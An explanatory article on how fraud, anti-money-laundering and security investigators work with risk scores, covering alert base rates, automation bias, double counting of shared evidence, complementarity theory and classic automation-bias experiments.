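# Investigators and risk-scoring models: automation bias, complementarity and the limits of more information

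## How people and risk scores share the work of investigating alerts

Banks, online shops, computer-security teams and child-protection agencies have far more activity than their staff can watch. Software first picks out the payments, orders, logins or phone reports that look concerning. An *alert* is a case that a rule or a model has flagged for a person to examine. The *investigator* examines the alert, then closes it, acts on it or passes it on. Some fields call this person an analyst or screener. Many alerts now come with a *risk score*, a model's number or label for how likely the alert is to be a real problem.

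Even an accurate risk score can do little good, because its effect depends on which alerts investigators open after seeing it, how long they look, and how readily they change their minds. Researchers study when a person and a model together judge better than either alone, and why telling people more about a model's output so often fails to improve their judgement.

### One alert, from payment to report

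Regulators require banks to watch for money laundering, which means hiding the illegal origin of money, usually by moving it through accounts until the trail looks ordinary. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) reports a two-year study of how one European bank handles alerts. The bank first checks every transaction against 70 to 100 if-then rules, and a transaction that trips one of them becomes an alert. A model then gives alerts from the simpler rules a score from 1 to 100 for how unusual they are. Coordinators, who are often former investigators, estimate how many people each batch needs. They hand out the alerts by type and urgency, and each investigator receives a list and a deadline.

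The investigator either closes the alert or *escalates* it, which means passing it to a more senior or more thorough stage of review. At this bank, that stage is a case team, which may merge several alerts into one case. If the team cannot close the case, the bank sends the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR). The model here scores only what the rules have flagged, so a launderer whose transfers trigger no rule never gets a score.

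Much of an investigator's work is gathering evidence. *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2024) describes investigators piecing together transaction histories, social media, model alerts and legal texts by hand. One vendor estimated in 2025 that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data before any analysis starts.

American reports go to FinCEN, the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a first report is due within 30 days of detection, and 12,148 institutions filed about 2.75 million reports in 2019. The notice divides the work into six stages but estimates costs for only the last three, as Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* points out. The stages without estimates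 include alert review, where most alerts are closed.

Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely learn the outcome of the cases they report, since official investigations can take months. In this field, a "real" case therefore usually means one that somebody at the bank thought worth reporting, which is a weaker standard than proof of a crime.

Card fraud decisions have to be made faster. The customer is waiting, so a model scores the payment or order at once. At many firms, the system automatically approves those with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and people review only the middle range, called the *review band*. Firms also tend to learn sooner whether a payment was fraudulent, because cardholders complain about charges they don't recognize. But a firm may never learn whether a payment it rejected was fraudulent.

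In computer security, software that monitors networks and machines generates the alerts, and analysts in a security operations center handle them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate those that Tier 1 escalates, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work.

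### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false mainly because laundering is rare. Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is laundering, and that a very good detector flags 99% of the laundering and only 1% of the honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 99 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 91% of its alerts are false. Ndichu and colleagues credit the security researcher Axelsson with formalising this point for intrusion detection, and regard it as still a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. They cite a measurement at one large security operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

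A stricter threshold can reduce false alerts but still miss most of the laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares detectors on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which roughly 1,700 are laundering. A simple rule on large amounts and cross-border transfers raises about 150,000 alerts and catches 525 of the laundering transactions. A machine-learning model with a strict threshold raises only 72 alerts, 64 of them correct, but misses 1,633 laundering transactions. An investigator would much prefer the model's queue, but a regulator might not, because the model misses more laundering than the rule does.

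Banks have reason to favour a long queue of alerts. Court (2026), in *Testimony of John Court*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that penalties for inadvertent omissions give banks strong incentives to over-report. Court speaks for a lobby of large banks that wants lighter rules, but his claim is plausible because a missed launderer can bring a fine, while a false alert takes some staff time. Deciding not to report may also be becoming less work. FinCEN counted the work of documenting such decisions in its 2020 notice, but Court cites FinCEN guidance of October 2025 that banks need not document them.

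Gerlings and Constantiou's figure for the share of alerts that are false, 95% to 98%, is an estimate from a 2020 review. A more recent estimate, made by the research firm Datos Insights in 2023, is 90% to 95%, and The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) repeated it in October 2026. Actual counts are older. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey *Getting to Effectiveness*, US banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing just over 640,000 SARs, or about four for every hundred alerts.

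The ratio is a rough guide to the share of alerts that are false. It can overstate that share because several alerts can feed one report, and understate it because a report records only a suspicion, which may be wrong. Still, the count and the estimates agree well enough that "more than nine in ten" is a reasonable working figure for general transaction monitoring at banks.

The *base rate*, the share of alerts that are real cases before anyone sees a score, varies between desks, however. A large community bank in a US government audit, as summarised by the software vendor Napier AI, reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on live alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass money along. It found that 61% of alerts from the old rules were worth an analyst's time, compared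 with over 89% of alerts from a new model. An investigator who carries one desk's habits to another will misjudge many alerts.

### Who decides, and what a score can change

In *automation*, the model closes or decides alerts itself, while in *augmentation* it provides information to a person who decides. The European bank tested both, automatically closing the lowest-scoring alerts in one design and showing the scores to staff in the other. A review band combines the two by automating decisions on the lowest- and highest-scoring alerts and using augmentation for those in between.

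Some current products decide alerts themselves, while others only recommend a decision. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) describes a British bank whose software agent investigates an alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds. The bank has not disclosed how much of this work a person reviews. The agent from the American firm FIS only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm every closure. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent, expects first-level review time to fall by more than 90%. If that projection proves correct, analysts will have the same formal authority but less than a tenth of the time to exercise it.

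The law is not fully settled on how far full automation is permitted. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara write that the final decision legally belongs to a human. Draft European guidelines from June 2026, as the compliance vendor Zyphe reads them, allow artificial intelligence with "effective human oversight, where needed", and the words "where needed" leave much open to interpretation. AI performance is also a reason for caution. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that the best of 14 AI models passed just 43% of a benchmark of money-laundering investigations.

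Where a person does stay in the process, a visible score can do three things.

A risk score can set the order of work. For example, a coordinator puts the alerts that scored 92 ahead of those that scored 15. This is harmless as long as someone eventually reads every alert. If the backlog never clears, the order also determines which alerts nobody will read.

A risk score can affect how much effort an investigator spends on an alert. An investigator may spend an hour on an alert scored 92 and two minutes on one scored 15. That is often sensible, but a longer search turns up more oddities, so a high score can itself lead the investigator to findings that seem to confirm it. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity and over-reliance on the tool's severity scores among the ways tired analysts cope with long runs of false alerts.

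The score can also sway the investigator's verdict. A transfer to a cousin abroad looks innocent with a score of 15 and suspicious with a score of 92. Scores are meant to have some influence of this kind, but the model may have computed the 92 from the same transfer the investigator is now reviewing. *Double counting* means treating one's own evidence and the score as independent when they rest on the same facts.

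Banks' usual remedy is to give investigators reasons for the score. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, holds that investigators need to know why a model raised an alert, according to RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring*. The reasons commonly take the form of *feature attribution*, a list of the inputs that pushed a score up or down, produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME. Such a list could expose double counting, since it shows which facts the model has already used, but it could also just make the score more persuasive.

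### A thousand alerts

Suppose a desk receives 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. This 5% base rate is in line with the figures for banks. A model labels 200 of the alerts high risk and 800 low risk.

| Label | Alerts | Real | False | Share real | Alerts to read per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 5 |
| Low | 800 | 10 | 790 | 1.25% | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% | 20 |

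This model is useful because a high label makes an alert four times as likely to be real as it was before, and a low label makes it a quarter as likely. But if an investigator closes every low alert unread, that decision is right for 790 of the 800 alerts (98.75%) and misses 10 of the 50 real cases (20%). A manager who looks only at the accuracy rate will think the desk is doing very well, even though someone who closed all 1,000 alerts unread would catch nobody and still be right 95% of the time.

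Of the 200 alerts with high scores, 160 are false, so an investigator who escalates all of them will be wrong four times in five. A high score means an alert is more likely to be real than those with lower scores in this queue, but the alert is still probably false.

The decision to read the low pile depends partly on money, since finding each real case there takes 80 readings, compared with five in the high pile. A harder problem is that a desk that never reads the low pile will never learn of the ten real cases in it. This is the problem of *selective labels*, where true outcomes are known only for cases on which someone acted. The bank's records will show 800 low alerts and no crime among them, so anyone who checks the model against those records will conclude that low scores are safe. A real bank faces much the same trade-off. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites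 a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, the same share that the high pile holds in this example.

### Leaning on the score too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. An investigator shows it by escalating a file because it scored 92, even though payslips account for every deposit. This is also an *error of commission*, which means acting on a wrong output. An *error of omission* is missing a real case because the system did not flag it or scored it low, as happens with each of the ten in the low pile. Not every error of omission comes from bias. If the bank has staff for only 200 readings and uses them on the high alerts, it misses the ten because of a choice about resources, which may be defensible. The word bias fits better when the investigator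 had the evidence on screen but didn't think it worth weighing because the score was low.

*Algorithm aversion* is the reverse, giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It could arise without any fault in the model. Ten high alerts drawn at random from the thousand will all be false about one time in ten. An investigator who has just seen ten false alerts in a row may well decide that the score is useless and start treating a 92 like a 15.

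*Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, an investigator relies on the score appropriately by closing an alert scored 92 after finding that the large deposit came from a house sale, or by escalating one scored 15 because the receiving company has no premises or staff. Appropriate reliance is hard because investigators don't know in advance which scores are wrong. Learning about the house sale helps them improve on the score only if the model did not already have that information. Agreement rates don't measure appropriate reliance, because careful investigators may agree with the model as often as credulous ones.

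*Complementarity*, the most demanding of these standards, means that person and model together perform better than either would alone. Suppose the high label picks out 40 of the 50 real cases, and investigators without the score would find 42, with the same number of false escalations. If investigators who see the score find 46, again with that number of false escalations, they meet the standard. If they find 41, they do better than the model but worse than they would without the score, so the bank would do better to hide it.

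### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method settles whether a score helps. Formal theory can show when a score should improve or harm the decisions of someone who reasons in a stated way, but not how investigators actually reason. Laboratory experiments can partly show this, because researchers control which outputs are wrong and who sees them, and so can trace a change in judgement to the score or to the way the screen presents it. However, the participants have usually never worked an alert queue. Experiments with professional analysts on real alerts are closer to the job, but the samples are small and researchers don't always know the right answer. The records of deployed systems cover thousands of decisions with real consequences, but selective labels affect the data throughout, and a new score is often introduced along with new staff or new rules. Interviews and fieldwork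 are the best way to find out what investigators think a score is for and what they do with it when the queue is long, but they are poor at measuring how often anything happens.

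## Theory: when a score should help, and how it can hurt

On average, a free risk score cannot worsen the decisions of someone who reasons perfectly. The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s: one body of information is at least as good as another for every decision if someone who has the first can always reconstruct the second from it. An investigator who has both the file and the score can ignore the score and decide from the file alone.

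Blackwell's result holds only on average. A score of 92 on an honest customer can mislead even a perfect reasoner about that customer, but over many alerts the reasoner's gains will at least offset such losses.

The result also assumes that the investigator knows how reliable the score is and how much it repeats what the file already shows. It assumes that the investigator searches the file as carefully with a score as without one, and cares about a mistake in the same way whether it came from following the score or going against it. Real investigators may fall short on any of these points, and then extra information can do harm.

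Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put the benefit and the harm into one equation. It holds for several common measures of error, including squared error:

*improvement from seeing the model's output = value of its new information to an ideal user − cost of using it imperfectly*

If the harm from using a model is larger than its value, the investigator would do better without it. The value depends on what the model adds to that investigator's knowledge, so the model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to it. A very accurate model that draws on the same records as the investigator may add almost nothing.

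### Combining a score with other evidence

The correct way to combine a score with other evidence is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of real cases set against the number of false ones. The example queue of 1,000 alerts held 50 real cases and 950 false ones, so the odds before anyone sees a score are 1:19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

*new odds = old odds × (how often the evidence appears in real cases ÷ how often it appears in false ones)*

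The model gives a high label to 40 of the 50 real cases (80%) and to 160 of the 950 false ones (about 17%). A real case is therefore 4.75 times as likely as a false one to get a high label, so the label raises the odds that a case is real from 1:19 to 1:4, a probability of 20%.

Now suppose the investigator discovers that the company receiving the money has no staff or premises. The model had no data on this, and the investigator judges from experience that it is six times as likely in a real case as in a false one. The odds that the case is real rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. Counting alerts gives the same answer. If 24 of the 40 real cases in the high pile and 16 of the 160 false ones involve such a company, that makes 40 alerts, of which 24 are real.

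Suppose instead that the investigator notices a burst of transfers abroad and treats it as six times as likely in a real case as in a false one. This time the model has already used the transfers. They put many of these alerts in the high pile, so they are common among its false alerts too. If 90% of the real cases in the pile and 90% of the false ones show such a burst, the alerts with a burst include 36 real cases and 144 false ones, and the probability is still 20%. An investigator who multiplies the odds by six anyway arrives at 60%, three times the correct figure, because the transfers have been counted twice.

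The same mistake can also make an investigator underestimate the risk. A low label puts the odds of a real case at 1:79, or a probability of 1.25%. If the investigator then sees regular salary payments, treats them as six times as likely in a false alert as in a real case, and forgets that the model already used them, the estimate drops to about 0.2%. The investigator may then close the file too quickly, and could miss some of the ten real cases in the low pile.

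Economists call the underlying error *correlation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites research in which radiologists made this error when using a model's predictions.

### How much overlap is too much

Overlap is not always harmful. Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI system that both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. They define overlap as the share of the system's clues that the person already has. The person in their model ignores this overlap.

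When overlap is below one half, this person gains from seeing the system's estimate, however weak the system is. Above one half, a weak system does harm because it adds little new information and the person counts the rest twice. A stronger system can still help, but the higher the overlap, the stronger it must be. When overlap is very high, person and system together never do best, however strong the system is, so the more accurate of the two should work alone.

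The range of system precision in which a person and a system together beat either one alone can be narrow. Suppose two thirds of the system's clues are ones the person already has, and the person's clues are exactly as informative as the background knowledge anyone would start with. If background knowledge alone gives an expected squared error of 1, the person working alone has an error of 0.50. With a system as precise as the person, an ideal reasoner would reduce this to 0.45, but someone who double counts the shared clues reaches only 0.48. With a system 0.4 times as precise as the person, the double counter's error rises to 0.51, slightly worse than working without the system. This person and the system together beat either one alone only when the system's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's.

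A better model may not reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if a stronger system simply draws more clues from the same pool, the proportion that the person already has stays about the same. A bank that replaces its model with a more accurate one trained on the same transaction records should therefore expect roughly as much overlap as before. A new source of data or a change in what investigators look at could alter that.

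Amin and colleagues also conclude that automation eventually beats assistance as systems improve. This assumes that the person never learns to allow for the overlap. An ideal reasoner in the same model always adds something, so the conclusion is better read as a reason to teach people about overlap, or to design screens that separate new information from old, than as a forecast.

Investigators may also give the score too little weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from the same research group, add a measure of trust to the model, and find that distrust can partly cancel double counting. The example queue shows how. The last column of this table describes an investigator who makes the same double-counting error but gives the high label only half its proper weight. (Weights work on the logarithm of the odds, so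 half weight means multiplying by the square root of 4.75, about 2.2.)

| The investigator's evidence | Correct probability | Estimate if treated as independent | Same, with half weight on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the model | 60% | 60% | 41% |
| Half shared with the model | 38% | 60% | 41% |
| Wholly shared with the model | 20% | 60% | 41% |

The distrustful investigator's estimate is nearly right when half the evidence is shared, but only by luck. Training this investigator to trust the score fully would improve the estimate in the top row and worsen it in the other two. A bank that wants to correct algorithm aversion would first need to know which row most of its alerts belong in, and few banks are likely to have measured that.

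Kong and colleagues also show that a more capable system can lower the accuracy of someone who ignores overlap. This can happen once overlap passes 50% if the person trusts the system fully, or about 86% if they give it only 0.285 of the proper weight.

The 0.285 figure is their estimate from real data, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. Help from AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though people gave it so little weight, but GPT-4o alone would still have been more accurate than the people it helped. In a simulation, the right amount of trust added about 2.6 points for GPT-4o's users and almost nothing for Llama's. The data are much less informative about double counting, because the overlap was too small to give a good estimate of how far people allowed for it. Answering quiz questions with help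 from two models that are now old is also very different from reviewing a fraud file.

### What complementarity requires

Avoiding double counting is not enough for complementarity. Person and model also have to make different errors.

At the desk where the high pile holds 40 of the 50 real cases, investigators without the score find 42. If the eight cases they miss are all in the low pile, choosing perfectly between the two verdicts still finds only 42. If all eight are in the high pile, the two together cover all 50. If the misses are unrelated, fewer than two cases on average would be missed by both. Two equally accurate models can therefore differ greatly in value to the same desk, depending on which cases each one misses.

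Differences between a person's errors and a model's are most useful when they come from *private information*, meaning facts that only one of them has. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several ways people and models differ, along with their goals, their past experience and how they reason about causes. A doctor sees how ill a patient looks, a judge hears the defendant answer questions, and an investigator can phone the customer. A model may have learned from far more cases than any of them will ever see.

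Private information is especially valuable when the target is rare. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Taken alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify treatment. If the two judgements are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance, which is high enough.

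When a person and a model disagree, someone must also work out which is right, and people are not very good at this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake news. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They favoured correct advice, but still rejected most of it.

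Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. As the theory would predict, though, when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The gain came from the AI being right in 77% of cases. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, which may be too many for a desk with a backlog.

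Research on whether people and models err differently enough to help each other has had mixed results. Amin and colleagues cite Steyvers and others (2022) for improvements in image classification. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) had less encouraging results with criminal justice data. It compared COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, with the judgements of paid online workers on the same 1,000 defendants. Twenty workers had assessed each defendant, and the researchers averaged their answers to produce a human risk score.

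COMPAS and the human score were each about 65% accurate, but they were not always right about the same people. Both were correct for about 49% of defendants and both were wrong for about 19%. Each was also correct for about 16% that the other got wrong. Someone who always knew which one to believe would have been correct about 81% of the time, so there seemed to be a lot to gain from using both.

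Tan and colleagues then trained models to capture that gain for the defendants on whom the two scores disagreed. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.50. On these defendants, COMPAS had an AUC of 0.49 and the human score 0.56. The best combination of the two reached 0.60, but a model that used the human score and the defendants' details without COMPAS reached 0.59, and the margin of error was about 0.07. Human and machine judgements differed, but not in ways that these models could use to improve the predictions.

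One reason is that both relied heavily on age and the number of previous offences. Defendants on whom they disagreed looked much like the others on those two facts, so nothing in the data showed which score to believe. The online workers also had no private information, since they saw only a short list of facts about each defendant and never met anyone they judged. They had no training in criminal justice either. The result is good evidence that different errors alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about judges or bank investigators, who can find out things the model has no record of.

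### When a better model makes checking less worthwhile

How much private information an investigator has depends on the effort they put into finding it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies an organisation that can let either a person or an AI system decide, but also wants the person to make the effort to learn about each case. A more reliable system makes better choices by itself, but it gives the person less reason to learn anything. An article on the work from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

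The example queue shows how this could leave a bank worse off. Suppose investigators catch every real case in the high pile. With the present model, one in 80 low alerts is real, so they think the low pile is worth reading too, and they find eight of its ten real cases. Now the bank installs a better model that leaves only four real cases among 800 low alerts. With one real case in 200, the investigators decide the low pile isn't worth reading. They miss all four cases, whereas they missed two with the old model.

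The bank has saved 800 readings and might consider that a good trade. The problem arises when the investigator, who bears the effort, stops reading sooner than the bank, which bears the loss, would want. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation which needs the person's effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person and to spend less on making the system reliable. It may even accept a biased system. For a bank, paying investigators to look in unpromising places seems more natural than buying a worse model on purpose. But their theory does explain why a bank cannot predict the effect of an upgrade by testing the new model alone, since the effect also depends on whether its investigators keep looking.

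### The cost of overruling the score

An investigator could combine the evidence correctly, search hard, and still follow the score too often out of fear of blame. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who faces a larger penalty for an error that went against the advice. The extra penalty might come from an audit or a public backlash. It might also be psychological, if people take the advice as their reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than equal gains.

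Suppose that escalating a false alert costs a bank 1 unit and closing a real case costs it 3. Escalation is then worthwhile for the bank when the probability of a real case is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose also that an investigator who closes a high-scored alert that later proves real suffers a further 6 units of personal blame. The investigator's own threshold for high-scored alerts then falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 6), or 10%.

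Suppose the investigator now finds reassuring evidence that the model had no data on, such as proof that the money came from a house sale, and that this evidence is half as likely in a real case as in a false one. The odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, a probability of 11%. The bank would want the alert closed, but the investigator escalates it anyway, so the kind of evidence the bank employs a person to find has not changed the decision.

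This investigator already knows that the probability is 11%, so training in statistics would not help. More generally, McLaughlin and Spiess show that fear of blame makes people follow advice more and never improves their decisions for the organisation. This fear has no effect when the investigator is certain of the answer, but it can have a large effect when a case is hard to decide. In some situations, every possible way of giving advice is worse than giving none, which is the reverse of Blackwell's result.

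McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people are afraid to close alerts that the system recommends escalating, it should recommend escalation less often. In borderline cases, it could also answer "don't know" or show no score. They find that the best cutoff for advice is generally not the one the system would use to decide alone, even when blame plays no part. A bank that turns an automated decision rule into a recommendation may therefore need to change its threshold.

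There is some evidence that people do assign blame in this way. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors judged an invented malpractice case. A radiologist misses bleeding in a patient's brain, although an AI system has correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, and the patient suffers permanent damage. Each juror saw one of two versions. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did.

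The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so the difference shows how much a second reading reduces blame, not how much overruling adds to it. An earlier experiment by the same team is closer to McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption. According to Penn State, jurors in that experiment were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for a miss when the AI had agreed with the radiologist than when it had disagreed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that if radiologists disagree with AI and are wrong, this will be used against them.

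Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, half the jurors sided with the patient. Only a third did so when they were also told how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. A bank could try something similar by recording next to each high score that four out of five such alerts are false, so that an auditor would judge a closed alert with that rate in mind. Reading everything twice would take more work. Michael Bernstein, another of the researchers, told the medical publication AJMC (2026) that a second reading lowers a radiologist's liability but takes more time.

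These experiments support the premise that outsiders punish people for overruling a machine and being wrong. They did not test whether radiologists follow AI more as a result. Managers and regulators, rather than a jury, would judge a bank investigator, and they might assign blame differently.

### Why a score tells investigators little within a review band

Even a very good score carries little information once an automated system has removed the easy cases. Suppose an online shop approves every order with less than a 10% chance of fraud, rejects every order above 20%, and sends the rest to investigators. Suppose also that the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that 15% of the orders scored at 15% are fraudulent.

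The odds of fraud are 1:9 at the bottom of this band and 1:4 at the top, so the odds at the highest score an investigator sees are only 2.25 times those at the lowest. Across all orders, from a 1% chance of fraud to a 90% chance, the odds differ by a factor of almost 900. The automated system has already used nearly all of that difference before an investigator sees an order.

Ranking within the band suffers in the same way. Even if half the orders sat at the bottom of the band and half at the top, the score's AUC would be only about 0.60, and it would be lower if the orders were spread evenly between the two edges. The accuracy a vendor measures on all orders comes largely from separating obvious fraud from obviously honest trade, cases the investigator never sees. Real scores also contain errors, and a few points of error can change the ranking of cases in a band only ten points wide.

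A single good piece of private evidence matters more than the difference in risk between the top and bottom of the band. If the investigator finds something six times as likely in a fraudulent order as in a legitimate one, the probability of fraud for an order at the bottom rises from 10% to 40%, twice that of an order at the top without such a finding. An investigator who spends most of the time on orders near 20% and hurries through those near 10% gives the score too much weight.

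These are also the borderline cases for which McLaughlin and Spiess consider withholding the score. The shop would give up little information by hiding it, and an investigator who cannot see a score has no reason to fear overruling it. The shop could still use the score to decide which orders to send for review.

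## Laboratory experiments on following and ignoring automated advice

The best-known experiment on automation bias used students and a simple flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid that was usually right with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

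Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching for events that required them to press a button. These events, a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map, happened 100 times in all. Half the students also had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

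| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (errors of commission), although they could have caught each one by checking the gauges or the map. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

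The aid still helped overall, adding about 11 correct responses where it was right and losing about six where it was wrong. Unaided students did better on the events where the aid failed, as the abstract of the 1999 article stresses, but not across all 100 events in Skitka's report. The aid was wrong about one time in eight. If students had kept reacting the same way, it would have stopped being worth having once it was wrong about one time in five. Wickens and Dixon's (2007) review of similar experiments put the break-even point at roughly 70% reliability. A bank's overall accuracy can therefore rise after it introduces a score, even as its investigators start missing cases they used to catch.

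Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. Telling the students how often the aid failed would probably not have helped much, since they already believed it failed more often than it did.

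In a second experiment, Skitka tried three remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some received training that told them they must check the aid or warned them about automation bias. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. Only the training affected errors of commission, which still averaged 3.25 out of six across all the students. The result for pairs is discouraging for banks that rely on a second reader. However, the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so a second reader with no other task might do better.

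Experienced pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But this may be because careful pilots tend to feel accountable, so it is weak evidence for a policy of holding people accountable.

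The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had never appeared. Investigators usually write up their reasons after deciding, so an auditor who reads that the customer's other accounts looked suspicious cannot be sure that the investigator saw anything suspicious in them. A log of the records the investigator opened would be better evidence of what they saw.

### Why people stop checking

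Parasuraman and Manzey explain such errors mainly through attention in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). People doing several tasks at once shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. If the aid has always been right, checking it takes effort and turns up nothing, so it comes to feel pointless. Researchers call this learned carelessness. Trust drops sharply when people first notice a failure, then slowly recovers.

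Parasuraman and Manzey use *complacency* to mean failing to watch the automation closely enough. It overlaps with automation bias because both come from where people direct their attention. They find both in experts and beginners, and conclude that practice alone does not remove complacency. Complacency is weaker when an aid's reliability varies over time than when it stays constant. Investigators may therefore check a model least when it performs steadily for months, which is what a bank wants.

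An investigator can also look at the right evidence without properly considering it. They may open the payslips of a customer scored 92 and read them only for signs of trouble. The log will record the same check as if they had read the payslips with an open mind.

Wrong advice seems to be more damaging than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a perfect aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated process plant. The aid then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. People whose aid disappeared became slower and somewhat less accurate, but those given a wrong diagnosis lost much more accuracy. Similarly, a low score on a real case does more harm than a blank one because it looks like the result of an assessment, whereas a blank score shows the investigator that nobody has assessed the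 alert yet.

### Numbers, false alarms and rare cases

A score can influence an investigator's judgement even when the investigator does not consider it as evidence. *Anchoring* is people's tendency to make estimates closer to a number they saw first. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

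Anchoring is hard to detect at an alert desk because a risk score carries information and an investigator should move some way towards it. Scoring out of 100 could make anchoring worse. A score of 92 looks like a 92% chance of crime, but in the example queue only 20% of alerts with a high label are real. An investigator who starts at 92% and adjusts downwards will probably stop too early. A bank could test for anchoring by giving two groups of investigators the same old files with different scores, since any difference in their verdicts could then come only from the scores.

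False alarms can lead people to ignore automated advice. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students track a target while watching a system for faults with the help of an automated alarm. They distinguished *compliance* (acting when the alarm sounds) from *reliance* (assuming all is well when it is silent). Frequent misses mainly reduced reliance, while frequent false alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more.

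The example desk's high pile resembles the experiment with frequent false alarms. Its investigators could become slower to act on high scores, and could also start to doubt low scores and spend time rechecking them.

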